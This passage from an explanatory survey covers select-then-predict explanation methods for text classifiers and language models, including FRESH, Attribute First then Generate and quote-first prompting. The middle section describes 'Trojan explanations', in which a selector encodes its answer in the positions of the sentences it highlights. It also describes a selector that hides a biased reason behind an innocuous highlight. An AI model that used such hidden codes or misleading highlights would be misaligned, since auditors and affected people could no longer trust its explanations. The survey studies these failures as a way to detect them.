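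The first term penalises leaving out words that the prediction needs. The other two penalise long selections and scattered ones, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their weights. Nobody had to mark the right words for training. When the system rated a beer's appearance, 96% of the words it selected came from sentences that people had labelled as about appearance, compared with 81% for a model that used attention.

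The predicted ratings were nearly as accurate with only a few words selected as with the full text. Lei and colleagues also tested the method on finding similar questions in a technical forum. Using about 12% of the words in the body of a question gave slightly better results than using the whole body (54.6 against 53.0 on a measure of ranking quality). Titles alone scored 60.0, so the body evidently contained a lot of distracting text.

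Training both networks together proved unstable. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found that such systems tended to select either everything or nothing. Their own pipeline, FRESH, trains the parts separately:

1. A classifier learns the task from whole texts, and a method such as attention or gradients scores how important each word was to it.
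2. A program keeps the highest-scoring 10% to 30% of each text.
3. A new classifier learns the task from the kept words and never sees the rest.

The scores in the first step do not have to be faithful, because the highlight explains the new classifier and not the old one. The table compares F1 scores on the full text with those of the best version of FRESH:

| Task | Text kept | Full text | FRESH |
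|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Topic of news items | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Findings of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of whole film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Checking answers about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The largest loss is on single sentences, which average 17 words, so the classifier saw only three or four words. Choosing the best version for each task after seeing the scores also makes the loss look a little smaller than it would be in practice. But *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) found no loss on Yelp reviews when it used FRESH with a different scoring method, which got 97.1, compared with 96.9 for the full text.

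### A selector that has already decided

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH cannot explain why it selected particular words. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that this can make the highlight worthless, because the selector sees the whole text and may decide the answer itself.

The selector could then encode the answer in its choice of sentences. Six sentences allow 2⁶, or 64, different selections. A selector could highlight the ban on pets to mean "24 hours" and the rent to mean "48 hours", and an answering model trained alongside it could learn the code. The answering model would still receive only the highlighted text. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation.

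To test whether real systems' highlights could contain such a code, they trained another model to predict each system's decision from the positions of the selected words alone. On news items with four possible topics, it was right 41% of the time for Lei and colleagues' system and 35% for FRESH, compared with 25% for guessing. On film reviews, it was right 69% and 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

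Jacovi and Goldberg concede that this does not prove the classifiers used the positions. There are also innocent explanations, since the pattern of positions shows how long a text is, and reviewers may put praise and complaints in different places.

Showing the highlights to people is another check, because people can't read a private code they haven't learned. When Jain and colleagues showed people only the passages FRESH had selected from film reviews, the readers judged the sentiment correctly 92% of the time, compared with 84% for random passages. When the task was to answer questions about a passage, they were right 69% of the time with FRESH's selections and 65% with random ones. The review highlights clearly carried information people could read, but the evidence for the question-answering task is weak.

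A selector can also mislead without a code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with bad reviews, so it predicts a negative review and passes on only the word "disappointed". The classifier then makes the same prediction from that word. The highlight looks reasonable, yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed the prediction. In the same way, the first step of a hiring system could decide against an applicant because of a foreign-sounding name and pass on only the mention of a missing certificate.

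Training the two steps separately, as FRESH does, makes a code less likely, although FRESH takes its importance scores from a model that has already learned to make the decision. A code is even less likely when a general-purpose model carries out both steps from written instructions, because nobody has trained the steps to cooperate. But this doesn't help with the film about Iran, where an ordinary word was enough to steer the second step.

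Yu and colleagues (2019) added a third network that makes the prediction from the words the selector left out. If it succeeds, the selector has omitted something relevant. This addresses the Iran problem more directly, because leaving out "Iran" would make the third network's prediction easier.

In Jacovi and Goldberg's own remedy, the model first answers from the full text and then selects a passage, and a program checks that the passage alone gives the same answer. Accuracy cannot fall, and the highlight is presented only as evidence for a decision already made. However, the method no longer guarantees that unselected text had no influence. It tests only whether the passage is sufficient for the answer, and in the 24-hour lease even the ban on pets would pass that test.

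*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) responds that Jacovi and Goldberg's demand applies to interpretations of evidence, since evidence has no meaning by itself. This is a fair defence of a highlight labelled "the only text the second step saw". But few readers will interpret a highlight so narrowly. An applicant who sees the mention of a missing certificate highlighted will assume it was the reason for the rejection.

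The two-step design makes a biased selector easier to catch. Unselected text can change the answer only by changing the highlight. An auditor could therefore change the applicant's name, run both steps again and compare the highlights. If the selector no longer highlights the certificate, the name influenced the selection.

### Written answers from selected passages

While FRESH chooses among fixed labels, *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to longer answers and to summaries of several news articles. A model copies relevant spans from the documents, groups them into one cluster per planned sentence, and writes each sentence from its cluster and the sentences before it. The cluster serves as the sentence's citation.

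They compared a version that used Google's Gemini Pro of December 2023 with ALCE, a method in which the model writes its answer and cites whole documents as it goes:

| Measure | Answers, ALCE | Answers, spans first | Summaries, ALCE | Summaries, spans first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences fully supported, judged by people | 87.6% | 94.4% | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Cited text per sentence, in tokens | 2,153 | 48 | 844 | 75 |
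| Time to check support, in seconds | 59 | 35 | 47 | 22 |

Citations became far shorter, and people checked them in about half the time. The citations supported the text better in answers but worse in summaries. ALCE has an advantage on support because it cites whole documents, which are more likely than short spans to contain every detail of a sentence. The quality of the writing fell only slightly, and people rated the answers 4.5 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.7 for ALCE. Producing a summary took about 50 seconds instead of 9, mostly because selecting spans was slow.

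Despite its name, this version did not enforce the separation. The prompt for writing a sentence contained the documents with the selected spans marked, along with instructions to cover "all and only" those spans. The model could still see the surrounding text, and it used it. Of 109 sentences that people judged unsupported, about 42% were partly supported, and the missing details often appeared right next to the highlighted spans.

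Slobodkin and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, with 447 million parameters, whose writing step received only the spans. An automatic classifier rated 53% of the sentences in this model's answers as supported, compared with 79% to 89% for the Gemini versions. The models differed so much in size that this gap doesn't show that writing from the spans alone reduces support.

Later systems use similar designs. *EviGen* (2026) writes clinical explanations from five pieces of text, selected by how much they contribute to a prediction. This selection raised the explanations' grounding in their sources by up to 11.2 percentage points compared with ordinary retrieval. Making the language model pair each step of its reasoning with one piece of evidence added as much as 23.8 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from this format. The explanation is meant to justify a prediction, but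 its grounding in the sources does not by itself show that the prediction had good reasons.

*LAQuer* (2025) argues that when a citation covers a whole sentence, a reader who doubts one detail must look through irrelevant spans. Its method lets the reader mark part of an answer and finds the source for that part. This is convenient, but the search happens after the model has written the answer, so the text it finds may not be the text the model used, which is the problem that selecting text first was meant to solve.

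### Quoting first with the document in view

The quote-first method in Anthropic's guide is simpler because the model extracts quotes and then answers in a single session. But the full document is still in the model's context, so the model can answer from text outside the quotes.

The closest measurement of the difference comes from Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*. They gave LLaMA-2-70B-chat 200 trivia questions that also contained a user's opinion, such as a tentative wrong answer. The model first rewrote the prompt without the opinion, then answered:

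| What the model saw when answering | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original prompt only | 62.8% |
| Original prompt and rewritten version | 74.5% |
| Rewritten version only | 80.3% |
| Question that never contained an opinion | 82.0% |

Accuracy was 5.8 percentage points lower when the model could still see the original text. Weston and Sukhbaatar conclude that the model kept using the opinion it had just removed. That is likely, but the gap is only about 12 answers, and the two prompts also differed in wording. The model was also rewriting short prompts, not copying passages from a document, so the gap may be a different size with quotes.

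One of their examples also shows that a two-step system can still answer from the model's memory. A user asked which American actor performs with the band Dogstar and suggested Johnny Depp. The rewrite left only the question, and the model correctly answered Keanu Reeves. Removing the user's suggestion improved the answer, but nothing in the selected text could have supplied it.

Newer models can produce evidence without losing accuracy. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered artificial questions that required two facts from texts of up to a million characters. They scored close to 100% whether or not they had to give evidence. With scores that high, the test cannot show whether the evidence affected the answers.

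Another reason to discard the document is that long inputs can themselves impair performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and programming. Performance fell by 14% to 85% as inputs grew longer, even when the models could retrieve everything relevant. It also fell when the evidence was placed immediately before the question. The proposed remedy is to have the model recite the evidence and then treat the problem as one with a short input.

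To test whether a model follows its own quote, a researcher could change the notice period in the quote but not in the lease, then let the model continue and see which figure it gives.

### Where the design works and where it fails

Selecting text before answering works well for questions that a few self-contained sentences can settle, such as how long a notice period is or how a beer's smell was rated, and for texts full of distractions. It works badly when the meaning of a passage depends on its surroundings. In *Loud and Clear* (2026), a model had to list the items under the heading "Verification" on a page with several columns. When it saw only pieces cut from the page, it included items from the "Product Tracing" column, although the pieces contained all the right words. It answered correctly when it also saw the whole page.

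Discarding text is particularly risky in contracts because they contain exceptions. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) describes a search system that removes text before the answering model sees it, partly to keep out exceptions that do not apply. In the forty-page lease, the 48-hour rule for furnished flats is an exception. If the first step discards it because the tenant did not mention the furniture, the second step won't have the text that would prompt a question about whether the flat is furnished.

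Jacovi and Goldberg add that selecting part of the text may make little sense for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the answer depends on comparing the two. Questions about a whole document pose a similar problem. To say whether a lease favours the landlord overall, a model would have to weigh most of its clauses, so an accurate highlight would cover nearly the entire lease.

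When an answer depends on something missing from the document, there is no passage to select. Suppose the tenant asks whether the lease restricts subletting, and the lease doesn't mention it. The first step returns nothing, and the second can't determine whether the lease has no such clause or the first step missed it. The second step can report that it received no relevant text, but confirming that the clause is absent requires a step that reads the whole lease.

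One way to stop the selector from deciding the answer is to run it without the question. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a selector could be a true summariser if it had no access to the task, though they say this is hard to achieve. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) gives an idea of how much useful information this can lose. A program kept a quarter of the sentences in each of 200 documents, and gpt-6-luna then judged claims that the program had not been given. It chose the correct label out of three 62% of the time, compared with 37% after random deletion and about 33% for guessing. A selector without access to the tenant's question cannot choose a sentence to fit the answer, but it may also remove the notice period.
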